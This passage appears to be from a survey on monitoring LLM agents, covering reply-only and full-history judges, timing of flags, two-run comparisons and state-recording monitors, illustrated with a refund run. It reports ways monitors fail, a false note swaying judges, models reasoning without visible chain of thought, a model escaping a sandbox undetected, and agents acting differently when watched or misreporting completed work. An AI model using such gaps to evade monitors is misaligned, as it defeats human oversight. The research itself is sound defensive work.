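Better rules or a stronger model would not prevent these misses, because a monitor cannot distinguish two runs that give it the same input. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies this to judges that read only the user's request and the agent's final reply. An agent that refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check may send exactly the same reply as an agent that did the check, so the judge has no basis for flagging one run and passing the other.

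The argument can be written out in one line. Let V(τ) be the monitor's view of a faulty run τ, and V(τ₀) its view of the clean parent, the correct run into which someone inserted the fault. If the verdict depends only on the view and on random sampling, then

V(τ) = V(τ₀) implies P(flag | τ) = P(flag | τ₀).

The monitor's expected paired discrimination is therefore zero for such faults, where paired discrimination is its flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on their clean parents. It may still flag many of the faults. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the fault, but it flagged the clean parents just as often.

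Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves a more general version. Let f be the true verdict on each run and q the function that turns a run into what the checker observes. A perfect checker h, with f = h ∘ q, exists if and only if runs with the same observation always have the same true verdict. The condition is necessary because h must return the same verdict whenever it receives the same observation. It is sufficient because h can then assign each observation the true verdict shared by all runs that produce it. This shows that a perfect checker exists, but not that an LLM judge given the same observations will return the right verdicts.

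The argument requires that the two views be identical, that one run be acceptable and the other not, and that only the view and random sampling affect the verdict.

The first premise holds less often for real agents than for edited test runs, because a real agent's reply tends to reflect what it did. The real agent that Mohammadi ran stated the refunded amount in all 20 of its refund replies. The judge would therefore see a wrong amount, but it would also need the price and the fee to recognise the error. If the agent skipped a check, however, its reply might not change at all.

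A more capable judge has the same problem, because its knowledge is the same for both runs. General knowledge can help with replies that are implausible in themselves, but it is an unreliable substitute for the missing evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured this for answers based on documents. On one dataset, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items passed, so chance is 0.5. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The study tested single answers, not agent runs, but an unseen tool result should limit a judge in the same way as an unseen document.

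The third premise does not apply to a judge that can gather its own evidence, since its verdict no longer depends only on the text it was given. For example, the monitor that Dip and colleagues built makes extra queries, which return different answers when the service ignores a condition. The monitor could not detect this from the count alone. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 516 agent runs in web search, files and databases, and office software. Judges that could use tools, including on a replayed copy of the final environment, scored on average 0.13 higher than judges that only read the record of the run. Scores were measured in F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges with tools still averaged only 0.72, so they were not reliable.

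Such judges may also disregard the evidence they find. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave tool-using judges a false note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied but still failed the run. This is a risk for any system in which a low-compute monitor screens runs first and passes its opinion to a more careful judge.

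A judge that checks the final state can still miss silent faults. For example, if an agent skips an eligibility check but issues a correct refund, the refund record is the same as in a correct run. A judge that reads only this record has the same problem as one that reads only the reply. To detect the fault, it needs to see the agent's steps, or a log of them in the environment.

### The judge of a food-ordering agent

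*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a judge in a deployed product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The three researchers work at Lumivate. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, applies dietary restrictions and places the order after the customer confirms. The study used test conversations in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated the conversations from 34 kinds of scenario, and each conversation had five to nine customer messages.

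The built-in LLM judge gave each conversation a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. The researchers compared the system's output with human reviews of the full conversations and tool calls. Reviewers recorded a problem as a pattern only if it occurred repeatedly.

In the first batch, human reviewers found 9 patterns, of which the automatic system had caught 2 (22%). With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The gate had passed every conversation, so it caught none of them, and the upper confidence limit on its catch rate is 14%. A third batch brought the total to 30 patterns.

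The researchers then sorted typical defects by how much of the conversation a judge would need to see. A defect is turn-local if a single turn reveals it, and cross-turn otherwise.

| Defect | What the judge must see | Researchers' rating of how often it was caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn, checked against the cart data | Low |
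| Items wrongly added to the cart or claimed to be in it | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Conversation stays escalated after the customer says "nevermind" | Whole conversation | Almost none |
| Agent loses track of which proposal the customer is confirming | Whole conversation | Almost none |

In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a monitor has to check the allergy against the items the customer chose earlier. In another, the customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine and coffee strength, and then says to confirm the order. The last message can be understood only by referring to the proposal three turns earlier.

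This fits the identical-view argument, but the study also found that the judge often noticed cross-turn defects. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with order confirmation or the cart. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Of the 30 patterns the human reviewers confirmed, 15 concerned state tracking, guardrails, recovery or safety, none of which had a category.

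The notes and scores had no effect because the gate didn't use them. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed rule written into the test. All 220 conversations passed. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. The judge had written notes on 144 conversations in which the agent responded, and the gate passed all of them. Without any flags, no statistical correction could recover the true defect rate from the gate's output.

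The result of 0 out of 23 is therefore evidence about the gate, and only weak evidence about what the judge could detect. A judge that reads only the latest reply would miss many of these defects, but it is unclear whether this judge was restricted in this way. Zhang and colleagues describe it in one place as scoring the transcript and in others as scoring the last turn, and its many notes about confirmation suggest that it had at least some context. The study is convincing evidence that a missing category and a missing connection can make a judge's observations useless, but weaker evidence of how much a judge misses by reading only the latest reply.

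The researchers also did not check how many of the notes were correct. The judge wrote one in 57% of conversations. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). If that sample is comparable to the conversations the judge reviewed, many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms, and a gate based on them would have failed many good conversations.

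The results are also limited because all the data come from one company's agent for one brand, and a single analyst counted the 23 defects. The generated conversations included more complicated orders and cancellations than ordinary traffic would, so the system might catch a larger share of the problems in normal use. The two labellers agreed on only 8 defective conversations, which suggests that careful human reviewers also miss many defects. The researchers propose adding the missing categories and letting a defect in those categories fail a conversation. They expect this to fix the labels but not to reveal many more cross-turn defects, though they have not yet tested it.

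### The refund run under both designs

In the refund run, a contract checker would pass the prices in line 2, which are positive, and the $72.00 authorised in line 4, which is 0.9 times the kettle's price. It would also pass the refund call if "queued", the status in line 7, appears in the clean runs. If it doesn't, the checker would flag the call, but it would flag every other queued refund too.

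If the customer had never switched to the toaster, the agent would have been right to make the same call for $72.00, and it would have received the same "queued". By the identical-view argument, a checker that sees only line 7 must treat both runs alike. Read access to the order record would help only a little, because the checker would see that $72.00 is more than the toaster costs but would not know that the customer now wants to return the toaster.

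A reply judge reads only the customer's request to return the toaster and the agent's answer, "Your refund has gone through." An agent that had checked the toaster, refunded $40.50 and waited for the payment to succeed could have sent the same sentence, so the judge cannot tell the two runs apart, whichever model it uses.

The table compares the two monitors on the three failures in this run and on two invented variants that suit them better.

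| Failure | Contract check on the refund call | Judge of the reply | Lines that reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72.00 refunded for the toaster | Missed | Missed | 2, 3, 6 and 7 |
| No eligibility check on the toaster | Missed | Missed | 2 to 7 |
| Refund reported as complete while queued | Missed, because the reply is out of view | Missed, because the status is out of view | 7 and 8 |
| Variant: the refund tool returns an amount of −$72.00 | Caught | Missed | 7 |
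| Variant: the agent replies in the wrong language | Missed | Probably caught | 6 and 8 |

The reply judge would need to see only one more line, the result of the refund call, to catch the premature claim. Detecting the other two failures requires evidence from both turns. The missing check requires the most reading, because a monitor can tell that the agent never checked the toaster only if it has seen or kept a record of every earlier step.

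## Letting the monitor read the whole history

A local monitor misses the stale refund and the missing eligibility check, so the obvious fix is to give the monitor, usually an LLM judge, the earlier turns too. This often helps in experiments, but some judges get worse with more history, and the question they are asked can matter more than the amount of text.

### What to include and what to leave out

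The designer can pass on the whole transcript or shorten it in several ways.

| View | What the monitor receives | What it loses in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | All requests, replies, calls and results, and sometimes the agent's reasoning | Nothing that is in the transcript |
| Calls without results | The customer's requests and the agent's calls | The prices, the fee, the authorised $72.00 and the word "queued" |
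| Calls with summarised results | The same, plus a model's summary of each result | Any detail the summary omits, such as which item the $72.00 was for |
| Quoted passages | Excerpts that one model picks out and another model scores | Whatever the first model does not quote |
| Requests and results only | The customer's messages and the tool results | The agent's calls and its claim that the refund has gone through |

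Quoted excerpts can show that the agent took a step, such as checking the kettle, but not that it skipped one, such as checking the toaster. If no excerpt shows the toaster check, the scoring model cannot determine whether the agent skipped it or the first model did not quote it.

A summary can also bias the judge that reads it. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor in which one role read the untrusted text and summarized it for another, which gave the verdict. The monitor gave about a quarter of harmless runs the highest possible score, too many to meet the 10% cap on false alarms. They traced most of this to the summary, which primed the second role to expect harm. Their monitor based on quotations did not have this problem.

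Designers sometimes leave out the agent's reasoning on purpose. Caldwell and colleagues remove it from every view except the full transcript, so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve a tool call.

### Five views of the same calls

Caldwell and colleagues compared five views on their benchmark, ScopeJudge. They gave agents 30 security-testing tasks in which the easiest route to the goal broke a limit set by the user. Five models produced 100 runs of 6 to 170 calls each. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 calls, with access to the full history up to each call, and the majority label counted as correct. Eight LLM judges had to accept or reject each call without seeing its result.

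In an example based on one of these runs, the user lets the agent read the support tickets visible to one account but forbids it from reassigning them. The agent finds an internal address that reassigns tickets and proposes to use it. The call is out of scope only because of the user's instructions, and a general policy written in advance would not mention it.

The table gives results for GLM-5.2, the best judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reacted very differently to extra history. Costs are per 1,000 calls and include the judge's own output, so a shorter view is not always cheaper.

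| View | GLM-5.2 recall | GLM-5.2 F1 | GLM-5.2 cost | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Sonnet 4.6 F1 | Sonnet 4.6 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy and proposed call | 0.000 | 0.000 | $0.79 | 0.005 | 0.011 | $3.01 |
| + user's request | 0.788 | 0.533 | $1.38 | 0.808 | 0.553 | $2.03 |
| + earlier calls | 0.872 | 0.637 | $3.22 | 0.428 | 0.494 | $4.37 |
| + summarised results | 0.863 | 0.639 | $4.81 | 0.403 | 0.480 | $7.51 |
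| Full transcript with reasoning | 0.862 | 0.656 | $6.01 | 0.436 | 0.498 | $8.07 |

Showing the judges the user's request raised recall the most. Without it, seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations, and the eighth, GPT-5.4-mini, caught a quarter of them. With it, recall ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, although the judges still had no information about earlier steps.

Adding the earlier calls raised GLM-5.2's precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and also raised its recall. Going from there to the full transcript nearly doubled the cost but raised F1 by only 0.02. Four of the eight judges did best with the request alone. Sonnet became more lenient when given earlier calls, so its precision rose but it missed more than half of the violations. Moving from the request alone to the full transcript lowered GPT-5.4-mini's precision from 0.35 to 0.26 and its recall from 0.87 to 0.63. Caldwell and colleagues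 do not establish why, but a judge may take a series of earlier calls that went ahead as a sign that similar calls are allowed.

The best judge's F1 of 0.66 is below the testers' average of 0.78, which comes from comparing each tester with the majority of the other four. The full view gives a judge the same material the testers had, so missing evidence cannot explain the gap. Individual testers scored from 0.63 to 0.89, so the best judge was about as good as the weakest tester.

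F1 may not be the right basis for choosing a view if a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm. For that case, Caldwell and colleagues recommend Claude Opus 4.8 given only the request. This setup caught 94% of violations but flagged 19% of all calls, or about nine in an average run of 49, and more than half of its flags were wrong.

Each combination of judge and view ran only once, so small differences between them may be noise. Nobody tried to mislead the judges, so the advantage of the longer views might shrink or disappear under attack.

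### Rating the request or rating the action

Pramod and colleagues varied both what the monitor saw and what it was asked. Their benchmark covers two kinds of misuse, split requests and instructions hidden in tool results, and includes harmless runs for comparison with each.

They used AUC, which Advani called AUROC, to measure how well the monitors separated harmful from harmless runs. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the operator lowers the threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. They computed it from the highest score that each run received at any point.

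The monitor in these results is Gemma 4 26B. A first flag is timely if it falls within the window explained below.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: timely first flag | Hidden instructions: AUC | Hidden instructions: timely first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | Agent's action | 0.904 | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| All messages so far | Intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 17% | 0.521 | Cannot meet the 10% cap |
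| All messages so far | Agent's current action | 0.952 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Passages quoted from the history | Quoted passages | 0.953 | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |
| User messages and tool results | Probability of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 14% | 0.511 | Cannot meet the 10% cap |

Reading the whole history raised the monitor's AUC on split requests from 0.904 to 0.960, as expected for harm spread over many turns. On hidden instructions, the same monitor was barely better than guessing, because the harmless runs in this part of the benchmark also contain the hidden instruction, but the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that rates the conversation as a whole therefore finds the same malicious text in harmful and harmless runs. Even at its strictest threshold, the monitor flagged 63% of the harmless runs.

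When the monitor had the same view but was asked about the agent's current action, its AUC rose to 0.985, and its AUC on split requests fell by only 0.008. Using a larger model to rate intent did not produce the same gain. Across Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the intent monitor's AUC on hidden instructions stayed between 0.58 and 0.71, while the action monitor's rose from 0.81 to 0.98.

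Asking about actions does not fully solve the problem. Pramod and colleagues cut harmful runs off at the point where the agent first commits to something harmful and had it refuse instead. With most of the models tested, the monitors that rated actions still flagged 28–48% of these refusals. The monitor that rated intent gave the refusal message itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with every model except the smallest. A refund monitor could make a similar mistake when an agent correctly refuses a customer who demands money they are not owed.

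### Good separation, poor timing

To measure whether the first flag comes at the right moment, Pramod and colleagues define a harm window for each harmful run:

W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. O_exec is the tool call that carries out the overall goal, or the message that commits to the goal if no call follows. The monitor's first flag, at message t*, is timely if E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec. In one 72-message run, the agent first commits to a harmful step at message 25 and completes the goal at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the run before anything had gone wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late to prevent anything.

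Every flagged harmful run belongs to one of three groups, so

recall = early share + timely share + late share.

The full-history monitor that rated intent caught 96% of split-request runs under the 10% cap, but the share with a timely first flag was at most 17%. Almost all the mistimed flags were early. AUC does not measure this because it uses only each run's highest score, regardless of where it occurred. If the agent does something harmful at message 25, a monitor that flags message 3 still counts as having caught the run.

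The researchers read 21 early flags and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, the transcript contained nothing harmful up to that point. Cadence was also partly responsible for the early flags, because the monitor that rated intent scored the user's messages as well as the agent's and often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful step. Adjusted for this, it performed about as well as the monitor that rated actions. Counting flags up to four messages early as timely, for any monitor, raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five cases tested.

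The monitor's timing was better for hidden instructions than for split requests, even though the median window was only 2 messages, compared with 10. Nothing before a hidden instruction is suspicious, so there is little to trigger an early flag.

Whether an early flag is an error depends on its purpose. An operator who suspects a user may want the flag before any harm occurs, but it would mislead an evaluator who wants to know which step went wrong.

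The exact percentages are uncertain. An LLM marked where each split-request window started, and two models chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 runs checked. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same runs they used for scoring. Choosing them on other runs lowered the timely share for split requests by about 12 percentage points on average.

### Failures that show only when two runs are compared

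Even the entire transcript may lack the necessary evidence. Suppose a service with many customers gives one of them another customer's delivery address. The transcript can look exactly like one in which the address is correct. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies failures of this kind, which are defined by a difference between two runs. A monitor can find the leak by repeating the request with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changes too, it depended on data it should not have used.

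Other examples include an agent that agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses and one that behaves differently when it believes someone is watching. In a shop, an agent might grant refunds more readily to customers who threaten a bad review, though each refund could look reasonable by itself.

Xu derives a limit on what any monitor can achieve from one transcript. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ that from faulty runs. The total variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of transcripts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If A is the set of transcripts that the monitor passes, its balanced accuracy is

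½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV(P₀, P₁).

When the distance is 0, every monitor scores 50%, as in the identical-view argument for local monitors. The formula also covers partial overlap. For example, when the distance is 0.4, no monitor can score above 70%.

LLM judges often scored far below the limit. In Xu's tests, nine models had to decide whether a stated value came from another customer's record. When the two customers' values were equally plausible, the models scored at chance, which is the best any judge can do. But when the value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, they averaged only 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right type for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The strongest of the nine were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet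 4, so newer models may need less help.

Next, Xu separated the effect of having a second run from that of having a rule for comparing the two. Judges with one transcript scored about 50%, even when Xu told them to imagine the second run and compare. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. With a real second run but no rule, they scored 65.8%. With both, they scored 90.0%.

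The rule must also specify which differences count, because an LLM may word the same answer differently each time. When the judges compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean runs.

### What length does

Xu also repeated the test with tool-use sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Judges that read a single run stayed at chance at every length because the evidence was missing. With a second run and the comparison rule, five of the seven models held steady or improved as sessions got longer, while Mistral 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points. Their scores on short sessions did not predict these losses. An average over models would suggest a gradual decline that none of them shows, so a designer has to test the chosen judge at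 the session lengths expected in use.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) finds a more general decline in accuracy among judges that choose the better of two agent runs or score each run separately. Accuracy was fairly stable below about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges that read both runs together declined most, probably because they had twice as much text to read. Many judges also failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run that followed a series of successful, harmless turns, seemingly because the agent's earlier good conduct counted in its favour.

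Very long transcripts may not fit into a judge's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. No ScopeJudge run was too long for any of the judges, but longer runs may need to be split. Cutting at fixed intervals can separate a call from its result, which makes both hard to judge. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, avoids most such cuts. Its method treats a point as safe if a tool result has just arrived or the user has just given a new instruction, and as unsafe if a call is still waiting for its result. Chunk k ends at

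t_k = min(S_k ∪ {t_{k−1} + L_max}),

where S_k is the set of safe points at least L_min steps after the previous cut. With a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 40, suppose the previous cut was at step 100. If the first safe point from step 120 onwards is step 123, the chunk ends there. If it is step 145, the chunk ends at step 140, even in the middle of a call.

A judge then reads each chunk together with a summary of what came before. It scores the parts of the chunk on a scale from 1 to 10 and writes a new summary for the next chunk. A final pass combines the scored parts into a verdict on the whole run. The team uses this method to select training data for coding agents and measures how well the trained agents perform, so its results do not show how many faults a judge misses when it reads in chunks.

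In the refund run, a cut just before the customer switches to the toaster would count as safe. The judge of the second chunk would know about the eligibility check only from the summary. If the summary read "refund of $72.00 authorised", the refund call would look correct, whereas with "kettle approved for a refund of $72.00" the judge could see the mismatch. State-recording monitors reduce the risk of omitting such details by fixing in advance what the record must contain.

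### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

Some full-history views include the reasoning text that the agent writes before it acts, but this text is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues link this ability to better pretraining and expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

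A monitor that reads only the actions can also miss things. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

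These findings matter most for monitors that try to infer an agent's intent. If an agent refunds the wrong amount by mistake, the evidence is in its calls and their results, whether or not it writes down its reasoning.

### What a full-history judge can see in the refund run

A judge that reads the whole transcript has the evidence for all three failures. It could block the refund call by scoring it before it runs, and hold back the premature claim by scoring again before the reply is sent. It still cannot detect whether the payment arrives later.

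The judge may still overlook the failures if its instructions are too general. Mohammadi tested this with the 14-billion-parameter model that had failed as a reply-only judge. When instructed to check each step, the model flagged every fault of the four types that leave the reply unchanged, and none of 100 clean runs. The runs came from a simple simulated support desk, so real conversations may be harder. Still, the judge for the refund run should at least be told explicitly to check the item, the amount and the eligibility.

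The wrong amount is easy to miss because $72.00 appears in the history as an authorised refund, so a judge that only looks for a matching figure will find one. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls a judge's failure to notice wrong values in a tool call "argument blindness". The missing eligibility check is easy to overlook for a similar reason, because the agent ran one for another item. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found signs that judges reward completed tool calls even after a change in context has made them irrelevant. Such a judge might give the agent credit for the kettle's check after the customer has switched to the toaster.

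These connections are relatively easy to spot because the run is only eight lines long. If the customer asked forty questions about other orders before mentioning the toaster, the transcript would still contain all the evidence, but the judge would have to connect a refund call with an eligibility check from much earlier in the conversation.

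## Keeping a record of state across turns

A monitor that records relevant facts as they occur does not have to search a long transcript for an old eligibility check. Its accuracy is then limited by the accuracy and completeness of its record, and most of the design work is deciding what to record and when to change it.

### A record, an update rule and a verdict

Let S(t) be the record after t events, where an event is a message or a call with its result. An update rule U produces the next record from the current one and the new event e(t):

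S(t+1) = U(S(t), e(t)).

Before the agent's next action or claim a takes effect, a verdict rule V compares it with the record:

V(S(t), a) ∈ {pass, flag, cannot determine}.

V receives the record and the proposed action but not the transcript, so the identical-view argument applies to records too. We can use it to decide what to keep. If an action would be right after one history and wrong after another, the two histories must leave different records. In the refund run, the record must therefore include the item the customer currently wants to return.

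Both rules can be ordinary code, LLM calls or a mix of the two. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) uses an LLM for both. At each turn, a memory manager updates a compact, security-focused record, and a judge then rates the pending action against it.

### What to record and when to change it

| Entry | What the monitor writes | What changes or cancels it |
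|---|---|---|
| Established fact | The value and the step it came from | A newer result, an expiry time, or an event that may have changed the value |
| Customer's current choice | The item, quantity or limit, and the message it came from | A later message that replaces or withdraws it |
| Pending obligation | A required step and the action that must wait for it | Completion of the step; a new choice can create a new obligation |
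| Authorised amount | The sum and the item it covers | Use of the authorisation, or a change in the price or terms |
| Side effect | Its ID and status: queued, succeeded, failed or unknown | A newer status from the system that carries it out |

The source step lets the monitor judge whether a fact is still usable. *Agents as Software* describes a calendar agent that checks someone's availability early in a conversation and schedules the meeting much later. The monitor should require a fresh check before the agent schedules the meeting. Obligations need their own entries because having the right facts is not always enough. For example, an exchange may involve an eligible item and a valid replacement, but if the policy requires the customer's confirmation, the agent must get it before making the exchange.

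The monitor also has to distinguish the agent's suggestions from the customer's choices. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) proposes a record for personal assistants in which each entry is confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. A suggestion from the assistant stays pending until the user accepts it. Tracking this status might have helped with the food-ordering agent that lost track of which proposal its customer was confirming.

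The strictest rule for completed work is to accept only evidence that the action took place. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), a step becomes "done" only when the system receives a valid receipt, and the agent's statement that it has finished does not change the step's status. The system also computes each step's status from recorded events instead of storing it separately, which helps prevent stale entries. If the refund monitor stored "eligibility checked: yes", that entry would remain after the switch to the toaster. If it stored a list of authorised items and compared it with the current item, it would detect the missing check as soon as the item changed.

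A tool call that returns an error may still have taken effect. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) counts a call against the agent's quota before the tool runs and does not restore the quota if the call fails. If a refund request times out, the payment may still have gone through, so the monitor should record its status as unknown and block any second refund until it can confirm whether the first one succeeded.

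### The refund run with a record

The table below applies these rules to the refund run. Each row contains only the entries that the event changes or the monitor checks. "Owed" lists checks that the agent must complete before a refund.

| Line | Event | Record before | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks to return the kettle | Empty | Item: kettle |
| 2 | Order lookup | Prices: unknown | Prices: kettle $80, toaster $45 |
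| 3 | Return policy | Fee: unknown | Fee: 10%; owed: kettle's eligibility check |
| 4 | Eligibility check on the kettle | Owed: kettle's check; authorised: nothing | Owed: nothing; authorised: kettle, $72.00 |
| 5 | Agent says that the kettle qualifies | Authorised: kettle, $72.00 | Unchanged; the claim passes |
| 6 | Customer switches to the toaster | Item: kettle; owed: nothing | Item: toaster; owed: toaster's eligibility check |
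| 7 | Agent calls `issue_refund` for $72.00 | Item: toaster; owed: toaster's check; authorised: kettle only | **Alarm before the call.** If it goes ahead, refund: $72.00, queued |
| 8 | Agent says that the refund has gone through | Refund: queued | **Alarm before the reply.** Refund: still queued |

The monitor flags the call at line 7 because nothing authorises a refund for the toaster and because the amount is wrong. If it logs problems without stopping the run, it raises the second alarm at line 8.

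In pseudocode, the monitor looks like this:

```
after a customer message m:
    item = read_item(m)                 # needs language understanding
    if item found: S.item = item

after call c returns result r:
    order lookup:       S.price = r.prices
    return policy:      S.fee = r.fee
    eligibility check:  if approved, S.authorised[c.item] = r.amount
                        otherwise, delete S.authorised[c.item]
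    issue_refund:       S.refund = r.status

before issue_refund(amount):
    if S.item, its price or S.fee is missing:
        return "cannot determine"
    if S.authorised[S.item] is missing or below amount:
        flag "refund not authorised for this item"
    if amount != S.price[S.item] * (1 - S.fee):
        flag "wrong amount"

before reply m goes out:
    if claims_refund_complete(m) and S.refund != "succeeded":
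        flag "claim without support"
```

Most of this is simple code that copies values and compares them. Only `read_item` and `claims_refund_complete` have to interpret free text, so they are the most likely to need an LLM.

### When the record misses the change of item

Suppose the customer writes "Actually, I'll send back the other one" in line 6, and `read_item` finds no item in that sentence. The record still contains the kettle, with $72.00 authorised for it. The wrong refund then passes the check at line 7, because the kettle has an authorisation and $80 less 10% is $72.00. The monitor still catches the premature claim in line 8, but by then the refund is in the queue.

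The same mistake can also block a correct refund, in which case the monitor is worse than having none. If the agent had understood the customer, checked the toaster and requested $40.50, the monitor would have flagged the amount because its record still listed the kettle as the item to refund.

Zhang, Kweon and Han measured how often an LLM makes such mistakes. Their agents worked through projects of 5 to 18 steps, such as buying equipment, in conversations of 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one step and changed the prerequisites of others. An LLM converted the project plan and the later revision into a list of steps and prerequisites, and matched each request to a step. A gate then blocked actions that the record did not allow.

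The LLM recorded the original dependencies and the cancellation correctly at least 99.5% of the time. It was less accurate, at 81.2% to 98.4%, when the revision replaced a step's prerequisites. The smaller of the two main models, Qwen3.6-35B, recorded a dropped prerequisite correctly only 68.0% of the time.

Small errors in reading requests also add up. When another model reworded all the requests, the share matched to the right step fell from 100% to about 97.7%, roughly one misread request per conversation, and the share of flawless projects fell from 100% to 78%. The researchers suggest that the gate should show which step it has matched and ask the user when it finds no match. The refund monitor could mark the item as unconfirmed after a message it cannot interpret, and return "cannot determine" for any refund until the customer confirms the item.

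### Records built by rules

*Agents as Software*, for example, describes a monitor that blocks a refund until the agent has verified the return receipt. After two calls, the monitor's record contains three facts (the user has logged in, order 4821 exists, and the customer has not yet shipped the return) and one pending obligation, the receipt check. After the monitor blocks the refund, the agent asks for confirmation of the return. The essay reports no measurements.

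The essay also warns that one run can produce different records, depending on how the monitor converts it into events. Suppose an agent reserves a resource and passes the work to a sub-agent, which reserves it too. The run breaks a rule against double reservation if the log places the agent's release after the sub-agent starts, but not if it places the release before. The designer therefore has to specify the conversion as carefully as the rules.

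*LedgerAgent* (2026) is a tool-calling agent that updates its record with fixed code, so it needs no additional LLM calls. For each new domain, a developer writes a map from fields in tool results to entries in the record, and rules for calls that change the environment. The system removes forbidden calls and sends the agent feedback. Because it updates the record only from tool results, the same design would record the prices and the kettle's authorisation in the refund run, but it would need another rule to record the customer's switch in line 6.

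*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule-based monitor on stored runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its user's task. The monitor's five general rules require approval, consent or confirmation before risky actions such as deleting something or moving money. On runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The benchmark's users send only one message, so they never approve a proposed action. The monitor therefore flagged every action of a risky type, and a keyword filter would have given the same verdicts.

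The monitor became more precise when it used facts from earlier steps. In the banking tasks, allowing transfers to payees that had already appeared in the account data reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. In a larger sample of 700 harmless banking runs, pooled from all the models in the benchmark, the same change removed 75 false alarms. The 24% false-alarm rate in the smaller sample is still too high for a monitor that blocks payments without human review.

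### Permissions that run out

Some rules depend on how often an agent has already done something. Shivakumar and colleagues designed Agenra, a policy language and monitor, for such rules. They proved properties of the monitor's core in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In their main example, an agent must send the public part of a report to Alice exactly once. The monitor's record contains the origin of each value, the address that a designated directory returned for Alice, and the number of sends remaining. The monitor keeps the address entry if a second lookup returns the same address and invalidates it if the lookup returns a different one.

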